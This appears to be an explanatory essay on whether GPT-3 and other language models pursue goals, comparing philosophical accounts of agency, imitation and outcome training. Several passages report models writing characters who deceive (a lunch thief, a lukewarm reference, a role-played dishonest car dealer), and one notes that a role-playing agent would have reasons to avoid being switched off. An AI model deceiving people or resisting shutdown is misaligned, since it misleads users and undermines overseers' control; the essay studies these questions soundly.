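# Whether GPT-3 can pursue goals, and how prompted language models differ from agents trained on outcomes

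## What GPT-3 is, and what pursuing a goal would require

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that computes how a piece of text is likely to continue. OpenAI released it in 2020. Although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, users soon found that it could answer questions, write working code and hold a conversation in the voice of almost anyone. People have disputed ever since whether such a system can pursue a goal, meaning adapt what it does to the situation in order to bring something about, or whether it can only continue text about people who do. Making progress on this question requires knowing what the model computes and having a definition of pursuing a goal that a system could fail to meet.

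### One token at a time

GPT-3 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, includes the example "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend". When the model is given this text, called the prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For illustration, "Bob" might get 0.70, "in" 0.08, a comma 0.06, and tens of thousands of other tokens the rest. The software around the model then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, which is called sampling. If it draws "in", it adds "in" to the text and runs the model again on the longer version, where "the" and "hospital" are now good candidates. The cycle repeats until the text reaches a set length or an end marker. The procedure has no separate step for deciding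 where the paragraph should end up, though the computation behind a single token may well take later words into account.

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns text into probabilities. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens of existing text, mostly from the web but also from books and Wikipedia, adjusting the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The weights were fixed after training, and Brown and colleagues stress that they did not change them when testing the model, even when they put worked examples of a task in the prompt.

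This design gives GPT-3 little memory. The prompt and its continuation together can be at most 2,048 tokens long, roughly 1,500 English words. GPT-3 also keeps nothing from one request to the next. If someone describes a plan to it on Monday and sends a new prompt on Tuesday, it continues only Tuesday's text. When a chat program built on GPT-3 seems to remember an earlier exchange, its software has pasted that exchange back into the prompt.

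### Several models under one name

Published experiments on "GPT-3" concern at least three different things. The original is a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict text, and OpenAI sold access to it as davinci. OpenAI later added text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which had gone through instruction tuning, further training that makes a model carry out requests. It classed the last two as GPT-3.5, a label that became public only some time after text-davinci-002 was in use. The later davinci-002 is a second base model and, despite its name, is not closely related to text-davinci-002 or the other tuned models. OpenAI's model page, *davinci-002*, presents it as a replacement for the older base models, not trained to follow instructions and with knowledge up to September 2021. The web pages in the original's training data stop in 2019.

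OpenAI's July 2023 notice, *GPT-4 API general availability*, announced that programs requesting davinci would automatically get a different model, davinci-002, from 4 January 2024. Outsiders can no longer rerun the early experiments on the original model, or use its replacement, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* list scheduled for shutdown on 28 September 2026.

Models with similar names can be trained differently, so explaining a model's behaviour requires knowing exactly which model it is. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrects an earlier post on this point. Its author had spent months attributing odd habits of text-davinci-002 to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which ratings of a model's own outputs push it towards outputs that rate well. Dozens of people heard this explanation without correcting it. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002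 by imitation, on replies that people had written and on model outputs that raters had marked seven out of seven. It used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003. The correction left the observations intact but put the explanation in doubt. The origin of the habits also remained unclear because the top-rated outputs came from earlier models whose own training OpenAI had not fully described.

Evidence about whether GPT-3 can pursue goals also depends on which model was tested. If davinci adapts a plan to a changed situation, training on text prediction was enough to produce the ability. If text-davinci-003 does it, the ability may come from training on human ratings. Failures are also hard to compare, because a base model may have continued the prompt as another kind of document, such as a list of exam questions, without attempting the task. And if davinci-002 succeeds on a test published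 in 2020, that may be partly because its training data included copies of the test.

### Three tests for pursuing a goal

Most definitions of pursuing a goal build on a contrast that William James drew. In a passage reproduced in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, he compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. If a card blocks the filings, they keep pressing against it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon climbs it or finds a way around. Romeo keeps the same goal and changes his path as often as he must, while the filings follow a fixed path whether or not it gets them to the magnet.

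A prompt can set up the same contrast in words. Suppose it tells of Nora, who must be at the station by nine, with a bus at the corner and a bicycle in the shed, and GPT-3 supplies each thing she does. Three tests then apply:

- There is a target. Over many runs, the choices tend to bring about one result, here Nora at the station by nine.
- The choices adapt when the situation changes, or when actions come to have different effects, so that the target is still reached. If the prompt mentions that today the bus goes to the airport, Nora should take the bicycle.
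- Effort resumes after an obstacle. If a user adds, halfway through, that the bicycle has a flat tyre, the next lines should find Nora another way to the station and not wander off into a chat with a neighbour.

Adaptation needs the most careful judgment because any edit to a prompt changes some of GPT-3's output probabilities. A different answer alone is therefore very weak evidence of adaptation. The answer has to change in a way that keeps the goal achievable.

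Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn this into a criterion: agents are systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they pick actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can set off left or right, but ice makes it slip in the opposite direction one time in four. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Setting off to the right therefore reaches the cheese with probability

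0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and setting off to the left with probability 0.30. Now put the cheese mostly on the left, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. The two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change sets off left. Or leave the cheese where it was and make the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times in four. The figures swap again, and the mouse should set off left in order to slide right. The worse ice makes for the sharper experiment, because a creature that simply heads for wherever cheese usually lies would now get it wrong.

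By this criterion, a rock that happens to plug a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider. A thermostat is not an agent either, because it would keep switching as before if the heater were rewired to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. They apply similar reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not, because its weights are frozen.

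GPT-3's weights are frozen as well, but that doesn't quite settle whether it is an agent under the criterion. People count as agents because they would usually adapt if suitably informed, and Kenton and colleagues note that people can be informed in ordinary language. A prompt is also ordinary language. If it states that the ice is worse today, the rule for choosing the mouse's moves in the rest of the text may change, even though the function from whole prompts to probabilities stays the same. Whether GPT-3 qualifies therefore depends on whether one counts the prompt as informing the system or as another input to a fixed rule. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, leans towards counting it as informing the system. It treats adaptation as a matter of degree that could be measured by speed, effectiveness and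 range, and it places language models high on the scale, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

A system can also fail these tests because it lacks the ability to pass. If a model cannot work out that a forty-minute walk starting at 8:40 ends after nine, Nora will miss her train whatever the target was. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures a model's abilities separately and asks how fully the model uses them. A pass can also mislead. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) warns that an unqualified behavioural definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. It also argues that the verdict can depend on the observer's categories. An experimenter can reduce both problems, though probably not eliminate the second, by fixing the target in advance and choosing one that the system's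 outputs can affect.

### In the prompt, in the weights, or in the training

People who argue about GPT-3's goals often mean different things by "goal". Some mean a goal stated in the prompt, such as Nora's nine o'clock deadline. If that sentence is deleted, there may be nothing left in the system that steers the story toward the station. A long story can have the same effect by pushing the sentence out of the 2,048-token window.

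A language model has no running memory in which to hold a stated goal, but it may be able to act on one by re-reading the prompt. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, examined a much later model than GPT-3, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, while it wrote short programs from lists of two to four steps. They found 122 attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier in the text, whose combined output encodes the next step before the model starts writing it. When they copied that encoding from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same step in C++ about 87% of the time on average. They argue that the model frequently re-reads the task, compares it with the progress visible so far, and turns to what remains, rather than carrying the goal forward as a person holds an intention. In support of this, they found that the model switched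 to a different step when they changed what the heads read from the task description midway through a step.

Qwen's model has had instruction tuning, so the finding does not apply to davinci without further evidence. The finding does rule out one quick argument against GPT-3, that a network with no lasting state from token to token could not stay on a task. But on the obstacle test, Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of the size they studied do not robustly keep to a goal when something unexpected gets in the way.

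A goal built into the weights would show up whatever the prompt, and GPT-3 gave little sign of one. In *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020), a symposium of short essays, Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, observed that the model lacks a coherent identity or belief state across contexts. It will praise science if the prompt is written as Sarah, who likes science, and disparage it if the prompt is written as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense. Askell attributes this to the training data, which many different people wrote. Her example concerns opinions, and a system could in principle voice any opinion while steering every conversation to the same end, but nothing in the example suggests that GPT-3 did.

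The training objective is the score that OpenAI's procedure used to adjust GPT-3's weights, and it rewarded giving high probability to the token that actually came next. This does not by itself show that GPT-3 has the goal of predicting well. The finished model receives no score when someone uses it, and the training text was already written, so no prediction could make that text easier to predict. Training for accurate prediction might produce a system that predicts accurately without aiming at anything. People disagree about whether it could also produce a system that aims at something.

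### A chameleon or an engine

In the symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that "GPT-3 does not look much like an agent", since it seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon, because it can pass for many different agents, and to an engine that many agents might run on. If it is like an engine, he suggested, perhaps we should assess those larger systems for agency instead of GPT-3 itself.

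Each part of the remark corresponds to a view that people hold today, and people who hold these views would describe the same transcript of Nora and her flat tyre differently. Some take the opening sentence at face value. They think that predicting text gives a system no goals, and that Nora's new route to the station is only a likely continuation. Others build on the chameleon and say the model imitates people who have goals. On their view, Nora, as a character, may pass all three tests even though the network that produces her doesn't have the goal of catching the train. The engine leads to a third view, that a predictor becomes part of an agent once a program carries out its outputs, feeds back the results and prompts it for the next step. People who hold this view would apply the tests to the whole arrangement of model, program and surroundings rather than to a story about Nora.

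## The view that predicting text gives a system no goals

Chalmers's remark that GPT-3 does not look much like an agent was an impression, but others have since argued for it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, gave perhaps the best-known argument in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. He was talking about language models in general, but his argument fits GPT-3 better than most later models because OpenAI trained the original GPT-3 only to predict text.

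### Prediction changes nothing

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton starts from this definition, by which a system without goals is not intelligent, however complicated its behavior. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this does not count, because predicting has no effect on anything outside the model: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." Similarly, even a very good rain forecast has no effect on whether it rains, whereas Romeo's climbing the wall affects whether he reaches Juliet.

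Sutton adds that without a goal, nothing the model does can be right or wrong. In chess, a good move is one that makes winning more likely, and a player can find out which moves those are by playing. A language model's training data instead pairs situations with what a person did in them. Suppose GPT-3 writes that Nora takes the bus. Its training determines how likely the word "bus" is at that point, but not whether taking the bus is a good decision. Sutton similarly objects to the common idea that training on text gives a model prior knowledge, which it can later refine through experience. He says prior knowledge is an early guess at the truth, so a model can't have it where there is no right answer.

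The last step in Sutton's argument is about surprise. A learner predicts what its action will lead to, sees what happens, and adjusts if the two differ. Patel pointed out that, when asked, a language model will predict how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agreed, but said the model would not change if the user then did something else. He also denied that next-token prediction is already this kind of learning, because in a conversation the next token is the model's own action and not the result of that action.

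This step depends on what counts as changing. Patel gave the example of a model that abandons one approach to a maths problem halfway through and tries another. The text so far has changed what the model does next, even though its weights are the same. Sutton was not persuaded, and in 2026 he emphasised the weights even more. By then he and his former student Khurram Javed had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he again called having a goal a central part of the mind, but his main complaint was that a language model's weights never change while people use it. Javed added that they do not object to training a model beforehand, even at length, as long as it keeps learning afterwards. He said that new text in the prompt does change the model's state, but that the model learned how to respond to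 such states earlier and is learning nothing more.

However, frozen weights are a poor reason to deny that a system has goals. A chess program whose weights are frozen after training stops improving, but it still picks moves that tend to win and finds a new line of play when its opponent makes an unexpected move. Sutton may be right that a system that cannot improve through use lacks much of intelligence, but the case against GPT-3 having goals has to be based on how OpenAI trained it.

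### Learning from what one's outputs lead to

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) distinguishes having a goal from having a function. A heart has the function of pumping blood, which it can do well or badly, but it does not pursue anything. He thinks the same is true of AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels photographs, because of how it was trained. AlexNet received an image and guessed a label, and the training procedure then adjusted its weights to make the correct label more likely. The guess did not affect which image came next, so AlexNet could not learn to choose answers that would lead to a better situation later.

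On Butlin's account, a system has goals if it learned to produce outputs because of what they contribute over an episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task. Reinforcement learning can teach this. In one common method, Q-learning, a program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it computes an error,

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

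where R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there by its current estimates, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. It then moves Q(s, a) some way in the direction of the error.

Suppose a program is learning to choose Nora's actions in a simple game. She can watch television, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or pump up her flat bicycle tyre, which earns nothing. Once the tyre is firm, she can ride to the station, which earns 10 points and also ends the game. The program's estimate of each action's value starts at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. After the first ride, the error is 10, so the estimate for riding rises to 5. The next time the program chooses pumping, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for pumping rises to 2.25, which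 exceeds the 1 point television earns. The program now ranks pumping above television, even though pumping itself earns nothing, because it allows Nora to ride to the station.

GPT-3 may have seen thousands of sentences about cyclists pumping up tyres. Its training pushed it to predict "pumped" wherever that word came next, whether or not the cyclist reached their destination. Butlin concludes that GPT-3 is not an agent, because its outputs in training did not affect its later inputs. When people use GPT-3, each new token is added to the text it continues, so its outputs do affect its later inputs. Planning for this effect would be useful, but GPT-3 had no opportunity to learn to do it. It might have learned to choose a word based partly on which words could follow, but Butlin would not count that as agency if it served only to predict the next word better.

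Butlin holds that an output is an action if the right kind of learning produced it, so a system that learned from results remains an agent after its weights are frozen. He disagrees with Kenton and colleagues, who generally do not count a finished policy as an agent.

### Goals of its own

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a stricter standard for agency. They require three conditions for autonomous agency: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. Their tradition models agency on living things, and their standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The bacterium has individuality because it continually produces itself, making its own membrane and the chemistry inside it. It has normativity because it must do this to survive, so sugar, which keeps it going, is good for it, and poison, which breaks it down, is bad. It has interactional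 asymmetry because it is the source of its own behaviour, swimming towards the sugar rather than drifting there.

Barandiaran and Almendros find that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and largely fails the last. People and machines keep the model running, and a bad answer does not threaten its existence. Engineers decide what counts as an error. The model also does nothing until someone sends a prompt, although they allow that it becomes less passive when its outputs feed back into its inputs. They argue that its text still has the structure of purposeful action because people with purposes wrote the training data. The model can therefore put the steps of a plan for Nora's morning in a sensible order without caring whether she arrives.

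This bar seems too high for many of the questions people have about GPT-3. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that systems have to different degrees, including planning and learning when outcomes differ from expectations. They count a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust as a very limited agent, although its makers chose its task. People still set most of the goals of current AI systems, but Chai and Railton do not think this disqualifies the systems as agents. A driverless taxi can pursue a destination that its passenger chose. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves accept that language models could comfortably count as agents on theories that equate thinking with processing representations of the world.

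### Which arguments survive outcome training

Sutton, Butlin, and Barandiaran and Almendros would agree that the original GPT-3 has no goals. They disagree about models given outcome training, meaning reinforcement learning that scores the results of what a model does.

Barandiaran and Almendros's objection applies fully to models trained on rewards. Engineers choose the reward, just as they chose the measure of prediction error, and the two philosophers treat both as external to the model.

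Butlin's objection mostly no longer applies to a model tuned by reinforcement learning, because the model has learned from the results of its outputs. How far ahead it has learned to plan depends on how long its training episodes were. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides, summarises a 2024 paper in which Butlin accepts chatbots tuned by reinforcement learning on human ratings as agents, with the reservation that they were trained on single prompts, not whole conversations. Such a chatbot could have learned to choose its opening words to improve the rest of its reply, but it would not have been trained in a comparable way to ask a question now so that it can give better advice three turns later.

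When Patel brought up models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that a system can have the goal of finding a mathematical proof, because someone gives it that goal. He limited the concession to mathematics, where a system can compute the consequences of a step, and said that it has to learn them in the physical world. His complaint about frozen weights still applies to any model that stops learning once people start using it.

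### Prediction as a one-token game

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel replied that imitation learning is continuous with reinforcement learning. He argued that imitation is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The model guesses the next token and receives a reward according to how well it predicted the true one.

The mathematics supports his view. Suppose a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next. If it draws one token at random according to its probabilities, and earns 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise, its average score is p. It can therefore score higher only by raising p, and GPT-3's training also raised p.

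But Butlin cares whether a system's outputs affect its later inputs, and in a one-token episode they do not. If the training text reads "Nora took the bus to work" and the model guesses "bicycle" in place of "bus", its next task is still to predict what follows "bus". This resembles a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, in which a system learns which of several levers pays best. Butlin had already argued that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, because doing well does not depend on exploiting the effects of their outputs on later inputs. That changes once an episode is two tokens long and the model has to continue from its own first token. So Patel may be right that imitation and reinforcement learning lie on one scale, but GPT-3's training sits at the very end of it, where there are no later results to act for.

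Patel mainly defended text prediction as a starting point. The Go program AlphaGo learned from human games, then improved further and became superhuman, although its successor AlphaZero did better without them. He thinks language models likewise needed human text before outcome training could teach them to solve olympiad problems or write whole applications. He describes engineers first building a base model that only imitates, then using reinforcement learning to make it a coherent agent with goals. He and Sutton therefore disagree much more about what language models can become than about GPT-3 itself.

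### Goals that the training objective leaves out

Even if Sutton is right that predicting text is not a goal, a system trained to predict text might still have one. Squirrels, one of his favourite examples, pursue nuts, although natural selection favoured them for leaving more offspring. In the Sequoia Capital episode, Sutton admired how a squirrel always gets into a bird feeder, no matter what obstacles people put in its way. James applied the same test to Romeo. One can apply it to a squirrel by watching the animal, without knowing what process shaped it, and one could test GPT-3 in the same way.

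Learning to predict text could also plausibly lead to such behaviour. People pursuing goals wrote much of GPT-3's training text, and a model can predict their next step more easily if it can work out what they want and how they could get it. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models can infer such properties of the people who wrote a text. A model with this ability might fit Nora's actions to her goal even in a situation no one had written about.

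Sutton could answer that a squirrel, unlike GPT-3, learns from the results of its actions. Butlin considers a case that isolates this difference, in which engineers train a second network to copy what a reinforcement-trained agent does in each situation. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, even if it behaves just like the original, because its own training took no account of the results of its actions.

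This makes his account consistent, but it also limits what we can learn from it. If the second network copied the first perfectly, it would get Nora to the station just as often, and anyone who wanted to predict or stop it would have to treat it the same way. Butlin says that his distinction is one among several, and that his account does not describe what makes an animal's behavior goal-directed rather than habitual. His verdict therefore leaves open whether GPT-3 can adapt its choices so that it still reaches a target.

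### What would count against the view

However well GPT-3 performs, its results would not refute Barandiaran and Almendros, because their conditions concern how a system sustains itself and where its norms come from. Test results could more easily count against Sutton and Butlin, if they come from a base model such as davinci.

According to the lecture slides, Butlin's 2024 paper treats a chatbot without fine-tuning as a borderline case, depending on whether its learning from the prompt is systematic enough, which is a softer verdict than he gave in 2022. An experimenter could test learning within a prompt by replacing the terms of the tyre game with meaningless symbols, so that the model cannot rely on what it has read about bicycles. The experimenter would let the model choose a move, add the points to the prompt and repeat. If the model came to prefer the move that earns nothing now but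 leads to 10 points, it would be using the results of its own outputs with no change to its weights. Sutton and Javed would probably still not call this learning, but it would be hard to maintain that the model does not change when something unexpected happens.

Researchers could also look inside the network. Butlin allows that a chatbot good at predicting users' responses could act for the sake of later results if it could also evaluate possible future states of the conversation and use both abilities to choose what to write. Evidence that a base model uses such evaluations would count against the view that text prediction cannot produce them.

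It is harder to test whether a model fits its choices to a goal, because people in stories usually do sensible things, so the likely continuation is usually the one that works. An experimenter needs prompts in which the familiar continuation would fail. For example, Nora might want to get to the station in a story where pranksters have swapped the signs on the buses, so the bus marked "Airport" goes there. A model that relies on familiar wording will put her on the bus marked "Station". If a base model reliably chose the other bus, did as well with many other invented rules, and switched back when the signs were corrected in the prompt, then training on prediction alone would have produced choices fitted to a goal. Someone who holds the view could still answer that the goal belongs to Nora rather than the model.

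## The view that the model imitates people who have goals

Many people who study language models agree that the goal belongs to Nora, and they think this explains much of what GPT-3 does. They point out that people with goals wrote most of its training text, from sellers describing sofas to columnists trying to bring down a minister. Training for accurate prediction should therefore push a model to infer what a writer wants, even though nobody labels the text with its writer's aims.

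### Inferring the writer from the text

Andreas describes the production of text in three steps. A person has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. From these the person forms an intention, for example to convince a buyer that the sofa is nearly new, and the intention leads to words. A language model gets only the words. To predict them well, it has to work backwards to the kind of person who might have written them. An ideal predictor would compute

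P(next words | text so far) = Σ P(writer | text so far) × P(next words | writer, text so far),

where the sum runs over all the kinds of writer who could have produced the text, each with their own beliefs and desires.

Andreas makes two claims about real models. The first is that, while predicting the next word, they sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer, or of people the text mentions. The second is that these representations cause what the model writes, much as a person's intention causes what they say. The first claim could be true without the second, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

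Suppose a prompt opens a negotiator's diary: "3 March. The shipyard wants 12 million for the ferry. We can pay 10 at most, and our old boat fails its inspection in June. They must not find out. At this morning's meeting I". To continue sensibly, a model has to infer that the writer is buying, that she wants a lower price, and that her deadline weakens her position. It also has to keep track of the fact that she is hiding the deadline from the shipyard. So "said we were in no hurry" is a better continuation than "said our boat fails its inspection in June", even though the second is true and repeats the prompt.

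Now insert one sentence before the meeting: "Last night their director offered me a job if the price stays at 12." The price, the budget and the deadline are the same, but the negotiator may now want the opposite result. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the model considers two possible writers, a loyal one who wants a lower price and a bribed one who wants to keep it at 12 million. The continuation "turned down 12 million" has probability 0.6 for the loyal writer and 0.1 for the bribed one. If the original diary makes the loyal writer 95% likely, the continuation has probability

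0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575.

If the inserted sentence cuts the loyal writer's share to 10%, this falls to

0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.15.

The software picks words at random, so it may still pick the refusal. The refusal then becomes part of the text and serves as evidence about the writer. The loyal writer's share rises from 0.10 to 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40, although nobody in the story has changed their mind. Andreas points out that a person has beliefs before speaking, whereas a model starts with no commitment to particular beliefs and gains information about the speaker as it produces the words.

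### What the evidence supports

Andreas first looked for this kind of inference in an artificial world small enough to check. He generated 10,000 documents, each a list of ten statements by a single author. The first type of author believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. The documents were not labeled by author type. He then trained a small network to predict them.

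Of the documents that the trained network wrote, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third, close to the equal thirds in the training data. Halfway through a document, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it wrote as that type 89% of the time. The network's documents contradicted one another, so the network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, but it could write as an author who had them. The experiment is evidence that a model can infer a writer's beliefs, but not that it can infer their goals, because these authors only list what they believe and have no goals.

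The results Andreas collects from real text come a little closer to goals. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted favourable and unfavourable ratings with 92% accuracy. By fixing this unit at a high or low value, the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints. In 2021, Li and colleagues edited a model's internal representation of a beaker in a laboratory procedure to mark the beaker as empty, and the model then never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

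The experiment that bears most directly on goals used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, Lin, Hilton and Evans got truthful answers about 38% of the time. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who thought carefully and wanted to tell the truth, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the test questions, so the model had to be responding to the kind of person who seemed to be answering. Andreas takes this as evidence that models represent desires, but the prompts may have changed which beliefs the model imitated more than which goals. People expect a professor to know more than most, as well as to be honest, and a conspiracy theorist may be sincere.

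Andreas reports that even with the professor's prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong. In one of his own samples, the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother's death, but then recalls that she always made it for them as a child. Models also have trouble with negation, and he says the existing evidence covers narrow slices of belief and desire. He suggests several causes. Training text isn't labeled with what its writer wanted, and a short context window cannot hold everything a person believes. A network also does a fixed amount of computation for each token, while planning programs can search through as many possibilities as a problem needs.

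His own samples also come from the tuned text-davinci-002, so they are weak evidence about the original GPT-3. They include a story in which Syd eats Lou's lunch and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine to stop Lou noticing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a comparable example from a base model, the one underlying Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story it completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Training on prediction can evidently produce characters who deceive others in pursuit of a goal, although that model is far more capable than davinci.

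### The predictor and its characters

Andreas concluded that his toy network was not an agent but could act like one. "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, extends this idea to GPT models in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* contrasts this view with earlier speculation about AI, in which one of the main possibilities was an agent with a built-in goal, such as stopping global warming. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra, and compares the model to the laws of physics. These laws have no goals, yet they govern a squirrel trying to escape, the fox trying to eat it and the tree the squirrel climbs. Similarly, one rule for continuing text can produce the ferry buyer, the shipyard's director and the weather on the day they meet.

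On this account, a good enough predictor could produce characters with any goal and any level of skill up to its own. Janus also rejects the compromise view that GPT-3 is an agent whose one goal is to play roles well. Such an agent would have reasons to steer the text towards roles that are easy to play and to avoid being switched off, but nothing in GPT-3's training rewarded either. Janus therefore agrees with Sutton about the network itself, but they disagree about whether it is useful to describe its output in terms of goals.

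Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the distinction to chatbots built on base models. A program places a short script containing a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's message, and the model continues the assistant's part. They think the model resembles an improviser more than an actor who has studied a role. If a user asks such a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it need not settle on one. At the end of the game, the user can ask what the object was, then have the software generate that reply again. The second reply sometimes names a different object that also fits every earlier answer, whereas a person who had chosen an object would name the same one both times.

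The game shows that a model can leave details undecided where a person would have settled them. The model could still have lasting aims, because an aim built into the weights could influence every version of the reply. Shanahan and colleagues nevertheless hold that the underlying model has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions".

Playing a character can still require a model to fit its actions closely to the circumstances. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a base model prompted to play a dishonest car dealer with two customers. One knows the car's mileage but not its age, and the other knows its age but not its mileage. To stay in character, the model has to mislead the first about the age and the second about the mileage, since the same lie would fail with one of them. A model that did this reliably with many different customers would pass the test of adapting to a changed situation.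 Shanahan and colleagues would say that it was only playing a deceiver, but they admit that the distinction "starts to look a little moot" once a role-played action has real effects, such as a customer paying too much for a car.

If a single sentence can replace something, it may not deserve to be called a goal. A stray line reading "Chapter 2: Caring for houseplants" is a better example than the bribe in the ferry diary, because bribes change what people want too. The line gives the negotiator no reason to stop wanting a ferry, but it could end the negotiation for good. A real negotiator who came across a leaflet about houseplants would put it down and go back to the meeting. The model would also write the shipyard director's diary as readily as the negotiator's.

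People who hold this view generally accept these facts and take them as a reason to attribute the goal to the character. That seems right, within limits. While the diary continues, the negotiator's goal explains why she hides the June deadline and helps a reader predict what she will do next. But the character's interests do not fully determine what happens. Writers often make their characters fail, and janus gives the example of the ambitious villain whose arrogance leads to a fatal oversight. If the diary reads like the start of a farce, the likely continuation may be that the negotiator leaves her notes in the shipyard's meeting room. The model might be able to work out a better plan for her and still not write it.

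### Whether the writers' skill sets a limit

Imitation also seems to limit how well a model could pursue a goal. A model that learned from ordinary negotiators should presumably negotiate only about as well as they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, disputes this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argues that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it.

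His clearest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by those primes. Whoever made the list could easily choose two primes and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict what follows, and factoring large numbers is very hard. Similarly, anyone can make a mistake without trying, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires knowing that person well. An actress who could do this might play the person perfectly, mistakes included, without being prone to those mistakes herself. Training on human text therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model has matched the people who wrote it.

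This argument is about what training rewards, and a model may fall well short of that. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models will not factor products of large primes. Commenters questioned his statement that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", arguing that there is no upper limit to how well someone can do the things people try to do. Several still accepted that training continues to reward better prediction beyond human level.

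His reply removes the limit on the predictor's skill but not on the character's. If a diary shows a clumsy negotiator, a perfect predictor will keep the negotiator clumsy. Something similar happened in the experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans, where larger models given the ordinary prompt were more likely than smaller ones to answer wrongly, probably because they had learned common misconceptions better. A base model behaves skilfully only when given text that a skilled person would plausibly have written.

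Yudkowsky also concludes that GPT models are not simulators. Their task is different from being human, so he would be surprised if they solved it by thinking as humans do. If he is right, a model could predict a negotiator's greed accurately without going through anything like greed itself. Yudkowsky and janus agree that the predictor and the character are different things, but in Yudkowsky's view the predictor need not resemble the people it predicts.

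### One character for every conversation

Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that a base model has no default personality. Chatbot developers wanted one, and an early method was to put sample conversations in the prompt. According to Marks and colleagues, one team in 2021 used fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. Developers later trained the model to play this assistant all the time.

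nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that the original description of this character left most of it blank. Developers wanted something helpful and harmless, but they said little about who would behave that way or why. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist traces most of the noticeable traits of current assistants to two sources. People chose some of them early on, perhaps without much thought, and the rest appeared as models filled in what nobody had specified.

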